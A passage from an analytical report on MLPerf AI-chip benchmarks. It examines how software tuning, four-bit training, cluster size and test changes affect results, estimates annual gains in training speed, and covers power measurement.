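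A same-chip gain of 10% or 15% between two submitters could therefore come from differences between their machines, but no plausible change in power or cooling would produce a 2.75x gain. The cleanest evidence comes when a company resubmits the same system, as Lambda did, or changes a single component, as in Lambda's CUDA upgrade.

### What engineers tune

A GPU runs a model as a long series of small programs called kernels, each performing one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Between kernels, the chip usually writes the result to memory and reads it back. Fusing two kernels into one avoids this by keeping the data on the chip. It also reduces the number of instructions the CPU has to issue, and issuing them can hold up a fast GPU.

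Engineers can remove the CPU from the process almost entirely by recording a whole training step as a "graph" that the GPU replays by itself. This was difficult for mixture-of-experts models, because the number of tokens sent to each expert changes from step to step and the CPU had to keep checking it. For Training v6.0, NVIDIA rewrote the code so that the GPU reads those numbers from its own memory. NVIDIA lists the gain from this and other changes on DeepSeek-V3:

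| Change | Gain in overall speed |
|---|---|
| Whole-step graphs and fused kernels | More than 8% |
| Overlapping communication between experts with computation | 8% |
| Faster routing of tokens to experts | 5% |
| Dividing layers more evenly among groups of GPUs | 4% |

The last change was to the parallel layout, which is how engineers divide the model among GPUs. In a pipeline, each group of GPUs holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group, so the slowest group delays the others. DeepSeek-V3 has unusual layers at both ends, which made the groups' workloads uneven. NVIDIA rearranged the layers among the groups until the imbalance was below 1%.

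Each of these gains is modest, but they multiply to about 1.27. NVIDIA separately reports that the GB300's training throughput on DeepSeek-V3 rose from 1,298 to 1,648 trillion operations per second per GPU in three months, also a factor of 1.27. The match may be partly luck, since NVIDIA doesn't say that it measured every gain against that starting point.

How much a technique helps depends heavily on the model. Graphs and fused kernels added about 8% on DeepSeek-V3 but 93% on GPT-OSS 20B, presumably because the small model gives each GPU so little work per step that delays from the CPU dominate. A large improvement in one kernel can also have a small effect overall. In v5.1, NVIDIA made its attention kernel up to 1.3 times as fast by moving it to 8 bits, and Llama 3.1 8B trained 5% faster.

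Some tuning just repairs poor defaults. AMD gained 28% on FLUX.1 by replacing the standard version of one kernel, which rescales numbers between layers. In v5.1, AMD's engineers found that each quality check took 15 minutes because they had assigned too many processes to loading data. Using fewer processes cut this to three minutes. Without these fixes, a system with the same chip would have been much slower.

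Inference has its own techniques, most of which concern how a system distributes requests. NVIDIA credits the DeepSeek-R1 gains in the server and offline scenarios to faster and fewer kernels and a better balance of incoming requests among GPUs. For the interactive scenario, it also used separate GPUs to read prompts and generate replies (disaggregated serving), spread the model's experts over more GPUs, and guessed upcoming tokens in advance. NAND Research's *MLPerf Inference 6.0* credits all of these techniques for the 2.77-fold server gain, but MLCommons allowed guessing tokens in advance only in the interactive scenario in that round, so it can't have contributed to the server result.

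### How four-bit training works

FP4 is the most important recent change affecting training results, and the hardest to attribute to either hardware or software. AMD's MXFP4 and NVIDIA's NVFP4 both store a number in four bits, with one for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, so it can have only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits needs simpler circuits, so a chip can fit more of them. Compared with the peak FP8 rate on the same chip, the peak FP4 rate is twice as high on Blackwell and three times as high on Blackwell Ultra.

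To cover a useful range with so few values, MXFP4 splits the data into blocks of 32 numbers and gives each block a shared 8-bit scale, which raises storage to 4.25 bits per number. One large number can make the smaller numbers in its block much less accurate. If the largest value is 48, the scale must be 8, because 6 × 8 = 48. The smallest value above zero that the block can represent is then 4, and every number below 2 rounds to zero.

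AMD reduces this problem with a Hadamard rotation, which replaces each group of 16 numbers with 16 different sums and differences of them. A lone value of 48 becomes sixteen values of 12, positive or negative, so the block can use a smaller scale. AMD rotates both matrices before multiplying them, and the rotations cancel out in the result.

Linear layers do most of the model's arithmetic, and each needs three matrix multiplications per training step. One computes the output, one carries the error back to the previous layer, and one computes how to change the parameters. AMD found that the last of these causes most of the instability in FP4. Two common remedies, random rounding and random rotations, did not fix it, but a fixed rotation did.

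The rest of the model stays at higher precision. *MXFP4 training for Flux models*, AMD's guide to training image generators on the MI355X, keeps attention, the main copy of the parameters, the optimizer state and the traffic between GPUs in 16 bits. NVIDIA runs attention in 8 bits for Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V3.

NVIDIA and AMD also use "healing", which means finishing a run in a more precise format to recover lost accuracy. NVIDIA's v5.1 entries ran the last few training steps in FP8. On Llama 2 70B LoRA, AMD's system keeps an 8-bit copy of the parameters in CPU memory during the FP4 phase. When it switches formats, it deletes the 4-bit parameters from the GPU and loads the 8-bit ones.

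In November 2025, when NVIDIA submitted FP4 results and AMD did not, AMD called the format "not production-ready" for training and objected that it often meant switching back to FP8 partway through. Seven months later, AMD submitted FP4 results that it called production-ready, although one of them also switches to FP8 partway through. The method may have matured in the meantime, but each statement also suited what AMD was selling at the time.

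The actual gain from FP4 is much smaller than the peak figures suggest. BestHub's *AMD Paper Finds FP4 Training Instability Is Not Due to Randomness* reports a gain of 9% to 10% over FP8 on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same MI355X. If FP4 had doubled the speed of even half the work, the gain would have been 33%. Converting numbers to FP4 and rotating them both take time, and the 4-bit kernels may run further below their peak than the 8-bit ones do.

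The gain from FP4 training needs both the chip and the recipe. The MI300X and the H100 have no FP4 circuits, so a better recipe would not speed up their arithmetic. Without a working recipe, a Blackwell GPU has to train in FP8, and its FP4 circuits go unused. Any percentage split of the credit would be arbitrary, so it is clearer to report the gain between chips in the same format separately from the additional gain from the new format on the new chip. For AMD's LoRA results, the first gain is 2.8x and the second is at most 1.23x, because the measured 1.23x also includes better kernels.

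FP4 is not yet the norm for training, even among MLPerf entrants. The investor site What The Chip Happened counted 64 of 227 Training v6.0 results (28%) that used it.

### How much of the speed other users get

Companies other than the chip maker regularly match its results. On Llama 3.1 8B in Training v6.0, five submitters each using 72 GB300s finished in 11.59 to 11.87 minutes. Lambda was fastest and NVIDIA second at 11.75, but the 2.4% spread is well within the noise for this test. In Inference v6.0, AMD's nine partners came within 4% of AMD's own scores.

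NAND Research, which discloses that it has worked for many technology companies, takes partner results as proof that others can reproduce the performance outside NVIDIA's laboratory. The results do prove that NVIDIA didn't depend on specially selected chips, but they are weaker evidence of the performance ordinary customers would achieve, because partners get help. Nebius, for example, credits "joint engineering efforts" with NVIDIA for its results.

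Arunachalam and colleagues published instructions that let anyone try to reproduce AMD's v6.0 training results. They provide ready-made software packages for each test, a configuration file for each chip, and a script that adjusts the operating system before each run. They tell readers to expect 87 minutes on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the official 86.84, and 92.5 minutes on FLUX.1, compared with the official 92.36.

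But such a guide explains how to reproduce the benchmark, and customers usually want to train something else. AMD's FP4 kernels load their settings from files prepared in advance for every matrix size in the test. The owner of a model with different dimensions would have to find new settings or accept a slower default.

Tests with default software have sometimes produced very different results. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis compared AMD's MI300X with NVIDIA's H100 and H200 for training. The MI300X was rated at 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 989 for the NVIDIA chips. In matrix multiplication tests, the MI300X reached about 620, or 47% of its rating, and the NVIDIA chips reached about 720, or 73%. NVIDIA's public software worked without help, but AMD's had so many bugs that SemiAnalysis needed custom versions from AMD's engineers. AMD entered MLPerf Training for the first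 time six months later. A well-tuned MI300X entry in 2024 would have been poor evidence of the performance most buyers were getting.

More recently, Lambda's *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques* estimated the gap on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. MFU, or model FLOPs utilisation, is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic that goes into training the model. Lambda says most large training runs achieve 35% to 45%, and that its engineers got above 60% on Llama models without changing the models' design. By those figures, a typical user gets between 58% and 75% of the tuned speed. This is one company's estimate, and Lambda has an interest in a large gap because it sells computing time and tuning advice.

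The gap also shrinks over time because much of the tuned code becomes public. AMD adds its improved matrix kernels to its open library, and NVIDIA used the open-source program vLLM for its Qwen3-VL entry in Inference v6.0. A customer who installs this year's standard software gets many of the optimizations used in last year's benchmark entries.

### Whether tuning inflates the results

One view is that MLPerf results are inflated because vendors spend months tuning software for a few fixed models known in advance. A company that changes its model every few weeks can't reach the same speed. FP4 results raise a further doubt, because training Llama 3.1 8B to a loss of 3.3 in an hour and a half is a much easier test of an FP4 recipe than a run of several months, in which small errors have more time to build up.

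The opposing view is that the companies that use most of the world's AI chips tune their software at least as hard as the vendors do. A 5% gain on a $100 million training run is worth $5 million, which pays for a lot of engineering. DeepSeek, for example, trained the original V3 mostly in 8-bit precision and wrote its own code to overlap communication between experts with computation. On this view, MLPerf shows what a capable team can achieve, and may understate it, since such teams can also change the model to suit the chip.

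The tuned figure is a reasonable guide to the speed a frontier developer can attain. A university group or an ordinary company would get a more realistic figure by subtracting 25% to 40%, if Lambda's estimate is roughly right.

For the rate of hardware progress, the size of the gap between tuned and ordinary speed matters less than whether it changes from one chip to the next. If ordinary users get 60% of the tuned speed on both the old chip and the new one, the ratio between the chips is the same for them as in MLPerf. If they instead get 70% on an old chip with mature software and 50% on a new one, a speed-up of 2 in MLPerf gives them a speed-up of only 2 × 50 ÷ 70 = 1.43 until the new chip's public software catches up.

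### Early software on new chips

Immature software also affects the vendor's own entries. When a new chip first appears in a round, the vendor's engineers have had months to tune software for it, but they have had a year or more for the previous chip. Comparing the two chips therefore tends to understate how much the hardware improved.

Blackwell's measured lead over Hopper on Llama 3.1 405B grew between June and November 2025, although the Blackwell chip was the same. The lead was 2.22-fold in Training v5.0. In v5.1, NVIDIA reported a threefold lead over its earlier Hopper results, this time with 2,560 GPUs on each side. NVIDIA had improved the code and moved to FP4, which Hopper cannot use. An estimate of progress based on the June results would have been about a quarter lower than one based on the November results.

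Software tuning can change a result more than switching chips does. In Inference v6.0, Nebius's system with eight B200s produced 6,462 tokens per second per GPU on DeepSeek-R1 in the server scenario, 2.2 times the result from the newer GB300's debut in v5.1, one round earlier. When Nebius ran both chips in v6.0 with eight GPUs each, the GB300 was 25% faster, so comparing the B200's v6.0 result with the GB300's v5.1 result would rank the chips in the wrong order.

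Vera Rubin's first results probably have the same bias. NVIDIA describes the GB300 baseline in Training v6.1 as "highly optimized", yet its unverified reruns had already beaten Vera Rubin's official times on three of the seven tests. Koparkar expects further gains from software. A vendor would want customers to believe that, but Blackwell's history supports it.

The bias may be smaller this time, because Vera Rubin is closely related to Blackwell. The developers of vLLM, which many companies use to serve language models, report that their Blackwell kernels also run on the new chip (vLLM, 2026). They had vLLM running on the chip before its general release and have since begun to tune kernels specifically for it.

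Early figures can also overstate how much a new chip's hardware has improved. vLLM reports that the new chip has 7.8 times the GB200's throughput per GPU on a test of AI agents at the same response speed, but it has only 5 times the peak FP4 arithmetic and 2.4 times the memory bandwidth. A latency limit can magnify a hardware advantage, because an older chip that barely meets the limit has to run very small batches. Running newer software on only one of the chips could have a similar effect. In either case, 7.8 is a poor estimate of the hardware improvement.

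An analyst can treat a launch-round ratio as provisional and recalculate it a round or two later, using new entries for both chips. If the vendor has stopped re-entering the old chip by then, the bias reverses, because the new chip's software keeps improving while the old chip's score stays the same.

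## Building a trend across rounds when the tests change

An equal-size comparison measures progress from one chip to the next. A trend requires several such comparisons in a row, but MLCommons usually retires its large training tests before anyone can make them. To work around this, analysts can plot the fastest time in each round, plot each test's gains against Moore's law, as MLCommons does, or multiply equal-size gains from successive tests, which is called chain-linking. The choice matters a great deal because the fastest time on Llama 3.1 405B improved almost threefold in one year, while a careful chain of equal-size gains comes to between 40% and 50% a year.

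### The fastest time in each round

Genkina's 2025 IEEE Spectrum article, *AI Model Growth Outpaces Hardware Improvements*, plots the best training times across rounds. The best time falls from round to round, jumps when MLCommons introduces a larger model, and then starts to fall again.

NVIDIA's best times show two such jumps between Training v5.0 and v5.1, which were five months apart:

| Retired test | Best time in v5.0 (minutes) | Replacement | Best time in v5.1 (minutes) |
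|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.3 | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 1.04 | FLUX.1 | 12.5 |

The 12-fold and 17-fold jumps in training time came from much more work in the new tests, not from slower hardware. In fact, Blackwell Ultra made its training debut in v5.1. MLCommons has sometimes added work faster than the best systems have sped up, and in that sense the title of Genkina's analysis is fair. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is more than twice the size of GPT-3, the model it replaced, and takes in four times as much text at once, as Genkina reported when it was introduced. But a heavier test doesn't show that chips are improving more slowly than they used to. Evidence of a slowdown would have to come from the periods between jumps, when training times fall.

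The size of a jump also depends on how much training the test's designers choose to include. For GPT-OSS 20B, MLCommons says it picked "a representative sliver of end-to-end training" to keep costs down. DeepSeek-V3 became the suite's largest model in v6.0, but its first record was 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, while Llama 3.1 405B took 7.07 minutes in the same round on the same number of GPUs. A trend based on the record for the suite's largest model would therefore have shown a 3.5-fold speed-up from the switch of tests.

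The periods when times fall have problems too, because a record depends on how many chips the submitter used. In Training v1.1, in late 2021, NVIDIA trained BERT in under 16 seconds with 4,320 of its A100 GPUs, according to BINUS University's *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law* (2022), a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article. NVIDIA's best BERT time in v5.0 was 0.3 minutes, or about 18 seconds, even though the company had released two new generations of chips in between.

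A record sometimes stays the same because nobody tries to beat it. NVIDIA's best times for R-GAT and RetinaNet were 0.84 and 1.4 minutes in v5.0, and NVIDIA lists the same times for v5.1. The sources for its v5.1 table include a v5.0 entry, so it carried over at least one old result.

The best time in a round can be slower than in an earlier round, despite better hardware, if the later run uses fewer accelerators. The best FLUX.1 time rose 37%, from 12.5 minutes in v5.1 to 17.1 in v6.0, but the v5.1 run used 1,152 Blackwell GPUs and the v6.0 run used 512 GB300s. Accelerator-minutes fell 39%, from 14,400 to 8,755.

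Some of that fall comes from the smaller cluster, which loses less time to coordination. For cluster size to explain the whole fall, the older system would have had to lose 39% of its efficiency in growing from 512 GPUs to 1,152. That is unlikely, because CoreWeave lost 31% on DeepSeek-V3 when it quadrupled a much larger cluster. The newer chips and software were probably faster, though by less than the 1.64 times calculated from accelerator-minutes.

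### Taking cluster size out of the record

Mattson and colleagues faced this problem in the first two rounds, v0.5 and v0.6, which were six months apart and used the same hardware. They compared 16-chip entries and found the 1.3-fold average gain described earlier. They also counted the chips used in the fastest entry of any size. The paper's text gives the average increase in that number as 5.5-fold, but a caption gives 5.5 as the maximum.

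A series of record times would have mixed the two and shown rapid progress over a period with no new hardware. Holding the size at 16 chips removes most of the error. The remaining difference comes mainly from software and rule changes, partly offset by harder targets. ResNet-50 had to reach 75.9% accuracy in v0.6, up from 74.9%, and two other tests also had higher targets. Because the systems were doing more work in v0.6, the software probably improved by more than a factor of 1.3.

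The same separation works on Llama 3.1 405B, which lasted three rounds, from June 2025 to June 2026.

| Round | Chip | GPUs | Time (minutes) | Accelerator-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5.0 | Hopper | 512 | 269.12 | 137,800 |
| v5.0 | Hopper (inferred) | 8,192 (inferred) | 20.8 | 170,400 |
| v5.0 | Blackwell | 512 | 121.09 | 62,000 |
| v5.0 | Blackwell | 2,496 | 27.33 | 68,200 |
| v5.1 | Blackwell | 2,560 | 18.79 | 48,100 |
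| v5.1 | Blackwell | 5,120 | 10 | 51,200 |
| v6.0 | Blackwell | 8,192 | 7.07 | 57,900 |
| v6.0 | Blackwell Ultra | 4,096 | 9.77 | 40,000 |

NVIDIA gives neither the chip nor the cluster size for the 20.8-minute record, but the chip was almost certainly Hopper. NVIDIA later described its 10-minute result as 2.7 times as fast as the best Blackwell run of v5.0, which puts that Blackwell run at 27 minutes. Genkina's report that Blackwell had the fastest time on every test in v5.0 therefore can't be right for this one. The largest entry in the round had 8,192 GPUs. If the record run used that many Hoppers, it took 24% more accelerator-minutes than the run on 512 Hoppers, which is believable for a cluster 16 times the size.

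If so, the older chip held the record in the round where Blackwell was 2.22 times as fast at equal size. Similarly, in v6.1, Vera Rubin had the fastest time on six of the seven tests, but NVIDIA set the DeepSeek-V3 record with 10,240 of the older GB300s.

The record training time for Llama 3.1 405B fell from 20.8 minutes to 10 and then 7.07, a 2.9-fold improvement in a year. Accelerator-minutes for the same three runs fell from 170,400 to 51,200, then rose to 57,900. The first step combined a new chip, a move to 4-bit arithmetic, better code and a smaller cluster. The second step came from adding GPUs, which cut the time by 29% but raised accelerator-minutes by 13%.

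Looking at Blackwell alone separates the effect of cluster size from the gain per GPU more cleanly. Its best time improved 3.87-fold from v5.0 to v6.0, from 27.33 minutes to 7.07. The number of GPUs grew 3.28-fold, which leaves a factor of 1.18 per GPU. That factor understates the software gain, because the larger cluster offsets part of it. Between v5.0 and v5.1 alone, the two runs closest in size showed a 1.42-fold gain per GPU.

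Accelerator-minutes therefore make a better series than record times, but their errors grow with the difference in cluster size. The series also ends at v6.0, the last round to include the test.

### MLCommons' chart against Moore's law

MLCommons publishes a chart that compares gains on each test with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Because tests enter the suite at different times, MLCommons normalises each one to the Moore's law line at its date of entry, according to the chart's caption, which insideHPC reproduces.

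Each new test starts at the value the Moore's law line has reached that year. Suppose the line starts at 1 and reaches 8 after six years. A test introduced that year starts at 8, and if its best time then halves, it moves up to 16. If an older test had already reached 50 when the new one was introduced, the new test would still start at 8, without the older test's lead over Moore's law. Each curve shows whether results on one test have improved faster than Moore's law since that test began. Reading the curves as a single trend gives a meaningless result.

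The Moore's law line describes transistors, while the curves measure whole systems. According to BINUS University, greater transistor density could account for slightly more than a doubling in performance between the early MLPerf rounds and June 2021, but the best results improved 6.8 to 11 times. That leaves a factor of roughly 3 to 5 for chip design, software and everything else. NVIDIA reported at the time that software and better networks had made systems with the same A100 GPU more than five times as fast in 18 months. These results did improve faster than Moore's law, but they reflect progress in engineering as a whole.

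Later gains come from systems of fixed size, which removes the largest distortion. MLCommons (2025) reports that between v4.1 and v5.0, the best result with eight processors improved 2.28-fold on Stable Diffusion and 2.10-fold on Llama 2 70B LoRA, while Moore's law predicts a 1.19-fold improvement over six months. But v5.0 was the first round in which Blackwell counted as available to customers, and the gains are about what a move from Hopper to Blackwell would produce. The comparison therefore seems to count the gain from a whole chip generation as six months of progress. Repeating that gain every six months would mean a fivefold improvement each year, which nobody has seen in equal-size results.

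MLCommons' figure of 2.10 is lower than NVIDIA's 2.51 for the same test and two rounds, probably because MLCommons starts from the best available system in v4.1, while NVIDIA started from its H100. In v4.1, NVIDIA's H200 completed the test in about 24 minutes, compared with 27.93 for the H100.

The measured gain also depends on system size. With 64 processors, Stable Diffusion's gain was 3.68 rather than 2.28. *Making AI work is increasingly a matter of the network*, a press report on the round, says that training time fell from ten minutes to three, but that it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from chips and how much from networking and systems engineering. If the chips contributed the same at both sizes, roughly another factor of 1.6 came from the network, the rack design or a weak 64-processor entry in the earlier round.

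Older tests show much smaller gains. RetinaNet improved 1.43-fold on 64 processors in the 19 months between v3.1, in November 2023, and v5.0, while Moore's law predicts about 1.73-fold. MLCommons takes the contrast as a sign that the industry puts its effort into newer workloads. That seems right, but it also means that a trend based on the tests vendors care about most will show faster progress than one based on the whole suite. In v5.1, for example, MLCommons singled out two generative AI tests for beating Moore's law, out of five that had carried over from v5.0.

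### Chain-linking equal-size gains

MLPerf results from different rounds can be linked in the same way that statisticians measure inflation. Because the goods people buy change over time, from typewriters to laptops for example, statisticians measure the price change over each short period using that period's goods, then multiply the changes together. Similarly, if chip B is 2 times as fast as chip A on one test, and chip C is 1.5 times as fast as chip B on another, multiplying the ratios puts C at 3 times the speed of A.

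Each link in the trend has to compare two results from the same test with the same number of accelerators. Different links can use different tests, as long as each link starts with the product that ended the previous one.

That last condition is easy to break, because "Blackwell" covers several products. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v5.1* reports that a rack of 72 GB300s completed Llama 2 70B LoRA in 1.26 minutes, against 1.598 for the best rack of 72 GB200s in v5.0, a gain of 1.27 times. The best cluster of 64 B200s, which are Blackwell GPUs in conventional servers, took 2.019 minutes. The GB300's gain over the B200 is 1.42 times in accelerator-minutes. The Hopper comparisons from v5.0 end at the GB200, so the 1.27 figure is the one that extends them.

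Three links connect Hopper to Vera Rubin. For the middle link, NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* claims a gain of up to 1.6x at equal scale, while the rough accelerator-minutes comparison on Llama 3.1 405B gave 1.28x. The table shows four chains. The annual rates in the last column use a span of 4.16 years, explained below.

| Chain | Hopper to GB200 | GB200 to GB300 | GB300 to Vera Rubin | Total gain | Rate per year |
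|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low link at each step | 2.22 | 1.27 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 39% |
| Llama 2 70B LoRA throughout | 2.51 | 1.27 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 46% |
| Largest language model available | 2.22 | 1.28 | 1.94 | 5.5 | 51% |
| Highest published link at each step | 2.64 | 1.6 | 1.94 | 8.2 | 66% |

The last chain is wrong, although every number in it comes from a real comparison. Multiplying three "up to" figures assumes that the same workload had the largest speedup each time. The 2.64 is for Stable Diffusion v2, which MLCommons retired before the GB300 had any training results, and the 1.94 is for DeepSeek-V3, which arrived a year after Hopper's last appearance in the chain. No model could therefore have run 8.2 times as fast on Vera Rubin as on Hopper in MLPerf.

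The LoRA chain uses the same test in all three steps, so it doesn't assume that a gain on one model carries over to another. Its weakness is that LoRA fine-tuning is a short, light job. The large-model chain comes closer to what most readers want to know, but its middle step compares clusters of different sizes and its last step switches from a dense model to a mixture-of-experts model. Nobody can check the effect of that switch without running DeepSeek-V3 on Hopper.

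The choice of test matters most in the final link, where seven tests are available. If the first two LoRA links are held fixed and the last varies from 1.4 to 1.94, the total ranges from 4.5 to 6.2. Measurement noise matters less. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* gives an error of roughly 5% for most tests. If each of the six scores has an independent error of that size, the error on the whole chain is about 12%, which would put the LoRA rate between 42% and 50%.

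### Turning the chain into an annual rate

For a total gain G over T years, the annual rate is

G^(1/T) − 1

T should be the time between the dates when each chip first became available to customers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, dates the H100 to 20 September 2022. Vera Rubin was still a preview system in Inference v6.1 in September 2026, and NVIDIA described it as generally available on 16 November. T is therefore about 4.16 years. For the LoRA chain, 4.8^(1/4.16) is 1.46, or growth of 46% a year and a doubling every 1.8 years.

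Taking T from the dates of the rounds is a common mistake, because it ignores how old the chips were when they were tested. The H100's LoRA time comes from v4.1, published in November 2024, exactly two years before v6.1, so a 4.8-fold gain would be 118% a year. But the H100 was already two years old when it set that time, so this calculation leaves out half the period NVIDIA needed to produce the gain.

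Using announcement dates can also distort annual rates. Epoch AI lists the B200 under March 2024, when NVIDIA unveiled it, but MLCommons counts the B200 and GB200 among the processors that became publicly available only between v4.1 and v5.0. A 2.22-fold gain from Hopper to Blackwell is 71% a year by the announcement date, but about 39% if customers first got the chip in February 2025. The full chain avoids this problem because its rate depends only on its first and last dates, though it is still sensitive to those. If large-scale supply of the H100 began six months after Epoch AI's date, the LoRA rate would be 53%.

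Software is harder to account for than dates. The first two links of the LoRA chain each compare results from different rounds, so they include improvements in software as well as hardware. Only the last link compares two results from the same round.

The middle link, from v5.0 to v5.1, is the most doubtful because NVIDIA moved its language-model tests to 4-bit arithmetic between those rounds. On Llama 3.1 405B, the same Blackwell chip gained 42% over that period. A GB200 with the v5.1 software might therefore have matched the GB300's LoRA time, and the whole factor of 1.27 would then come from software and number format. Without that link, the low chain's total falls to 3.1 and its rate to 31% a year.

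The chain also leaves out some software progress. Its link to the GB300 uses v5.1 software and its link from the GB300 uses v6.1 software, so it misses any software gains on the GB300 between those rounds. Lambda reports that its rack of GB300s became 1.23 times as fast on Llama 3.1 8B over part of that period. A similar gain on LoRA would raise the chain to 5.9 and the rate to 53%. NVIDIA's best LoRA time with 512 GB300s was 0.40 minutes in both v5.1 and v6.0, which is some reason to doubt that LoRA gained as much, though a 24-second run may have left little room for improvement.

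On this evidence, training speed per accelerator on NVIDIA's tuned systems rose by roughly 40% to 50% a year between late 2022 and late 2026, including gains from chips, number formats and some of the software. Chips and racks alone raised it by about 30% to 40% a year. That estimate may be slightly low, because new chips enter MLPerf with immature software.

### Why peak performance gives a lower rate

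Epoch AI estimates that the peak speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. At that rate, peak speed would increase 3.6-fold over 4.16 years, compared with a 4.8-fold gain for the LoRA chain. The two figures differ mainly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI collects the peak speeds that many manufacturers have specified for their chips over many years, and compares them in the same number format. NVIDIA's recent chips fit Epoch AI's trend closely. The H100 has a 16-bit peak of 990 trillion operations per second, and the GB200 and Blackwell Ultra both have about 2,500 trillion per GPU. That is a 2.5-fold gain, or 37% a year, from September 2022 to August 2025, Epoch AI's date for Blackwell Ultra.

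Splitting this period into its two steps shows where MLPerf departs from the trend:

| Step | Gain in 16-bit peak | Gain on Llama 2 70B LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB200 | 2.5 | 2.51 |
| GB200 to Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 1.0 | 1.27 |

The first step agrees almost exactly, though partly by luck, since these systems didn't train in 16 bits. In the second, the 16-bit peak did not change, but NVIDIA increased 4-bit speed and memory capacity by half each. According to NVIDIA, the extra memory let the whole LoRA model fit on one GPU without offloading data to the CPU's memory. A series of 16-bit peaks can't reflect either change, or the new software that came with them.

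Epoch AI treats smaller number formats as a separate source of progress. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that chips with special circuits for these formats were on average about 8 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit integers. MLPerf results include whatever part of such a gain a system can use while still meeting the quality target. The move from 8 bits to 4 happened once, between 2022 and 2026, and there are few bits left to remove. Extending the 40% to 50% rate to 2030 therefore assumes that something else will replace that gain.

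The share of peak performance that real work achieves can also change. Epoch AI puts it between 20% and 70% for training. Its later analysis of training compute found that this share had risen about 1.1-fold a year across 22 models, with a 90% range from no change to 1.2. Multiplying 1.36 by 1.1 gives 1.5, or 50% a year, which is close to the MLPerf chains. This would reconcile the two rates, but Epoch AI left the factor out of its analysis because the sample was so small, and the share cannot grow past 100%.

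Memory bandwidth has doubled only about every four years, or 18% to 19% a year, so a job that spends most of its time waiting for data will improve more slowly than the peak figures suggest.

Analysts can use the peak trend to estimate how much raw arithmetic new chips will supply, and the chain to estimate how much sooner a well-tuned training job will finish on the same number of chips. The measured gains in the chain already include the effects of smaller number formats and better use of the peak, so adding a separate allowance for either would count it twice.

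## Converting speed into performance per watt and per dollar

A chip that trains a model 1.5 times as fast is a bad bargain if it costs twice as much to run. MLPerf's tables contain no prices and give power for only some entries, so an analyst often needs figures from elsewhere to turn speed into efficiency. For power, the calculation is

change in performance per watt = speed-up ÷ change in power draw

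In KRAI's comparison of two Hopper products, the GH200 was slower than the H200 but drew so much less power that it used 2% to 5% less energy per training run.

### What MLPerf meters

Companies may submit power readings with an MLPerf result but don't have to. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which covers the whole system because a GPU's own reading misses the CPUs that load data and the switches that carry traffic between servers. The paper also warns against using a chip's thermal design power, the heat its cooling must be able to remove, instead of a reading. Such ratings often greatly overstate real consumption.

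To measure power during inference, the submitter connects the system to a SPEC-approved power analyser. A second computer synchronises its clock with the system's, starts LoadGen and logs the analyser's readings. A trial run finds the peak current and voltage so the analyser can use a narrower, more accurate range for the scored run. Tests shorter than 60 seconds repeat until they reach that length. Dividing samples per second by watts gives the efficiency score, in samples per joule.

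Training entrants measure power with the sensors already in their servers or power distribution units, because nobody can attach a meter to every server in a cluster of thousands. They document how accurate the sensors are and may estimate the power of network switches that don't report it. Software then adds up the power readings between the start and stop of the training clock to get the energy for the run. Firmus' *Global leadership* explains how the company, which cools its servers by immersing them in liquid, did this for Training v4.0. Firmus took its readings at the power shelves that feed each rack, as far upstream as it could.

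MLPerf's power measurements exclude separate storage machines, data preparation and the building's cooling plant. Excluding the cooling plant favours liquid-cooled designs, because the fans inside an air-cooled server add to its metered power while the pumps and chillers that serve a liquid-cooled rack do not. A metered comparison between an old air-cooled server and a new liquid-cooled rack would somewhat overstate the gain in performance per watt.

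### What the power results show

Power measurement started with Inference v1.0 in 2021, when 864 of the round's 1,994 results included it, according to a press release on Business Wire. Tschand and colleagues analysed 1,841 power results from 60 systems, but only 12 of those results were for training. Inference v5.1, in September 2025, had two power submissions, from Lenovo for a data-centre system and GATEOverflow for an edge system, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). Kanter used the announcement to ask for more power submissions. One submission can contain many results, so the submission and result counts aren't directly comparable, but two organisations are too few to establish an industry trend.

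The most dramatic trend Tschand and colleagues report is a more than 100-fold rise in energy efficiency on the language models GPT-J and Llama 2 in about a year. Hardware can't explain most of that, since a full chip generation, from Hopper to Blackwell, raised training speed by only 2.2 to 2.6 times. A weak first entry would inflate the later gain. A change of units may also have inflated the gain for GPT-J. MLPerf reported its results in samples per second up to v4.0 and in tokens per second from v4.1, and an average GPT-J sample is about 69 tokens long. The paper describes converting between the two for a different chart but not for this one. Llama 2 was measured in tokens from the start, so units can't account for its gain.

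The paper's smaller comparisons are more useful. In one, successive versions of a chip ran BERT with the same software. The newest was 1.72 times as fast and drew 38% of the power, so it did 4.5 times as much work per joule (the paper rounds this to 4). Measuring only speed would have missed more than half of the improvement. However, MLPerf didn't verify these figures. Another comparison paired inference systems that had identical hardware in consecutive rounds. Efficiency rose in 89% of the pairs, and by more than half in 18% of them, so efficiency trends, like speed trends, mix software gains with hardware gains.

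The few training results show how much more energy large clusters use for the same task. On Llama 2 70B LoRA, using 64 times as many accelerators cut the time by 93% and raised energy use 3.8-fold. Accelerator-minutes rose about 4.5-fold, so each accelerator drew roughly 15% less power on average, presumably because chips use less power while waiting for data. Accelerator-minutes are therefore only a rough proxy for energy, and they overstate the extra energy that larger clusters use.

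### The Kimi K3 comparison

NVIDIA's headline efficiency claim from Endpoints v1.0 compares Vera Rubin with the GB300 on Kimi K3. Except for the ratios, the first five rows below come from NVIDIA's footnote to the claim. The rest of the table comes from dividing those figures.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 32 | 48 | 0.67 |
| Requests in progress | 1,024 | 48 | 21 |
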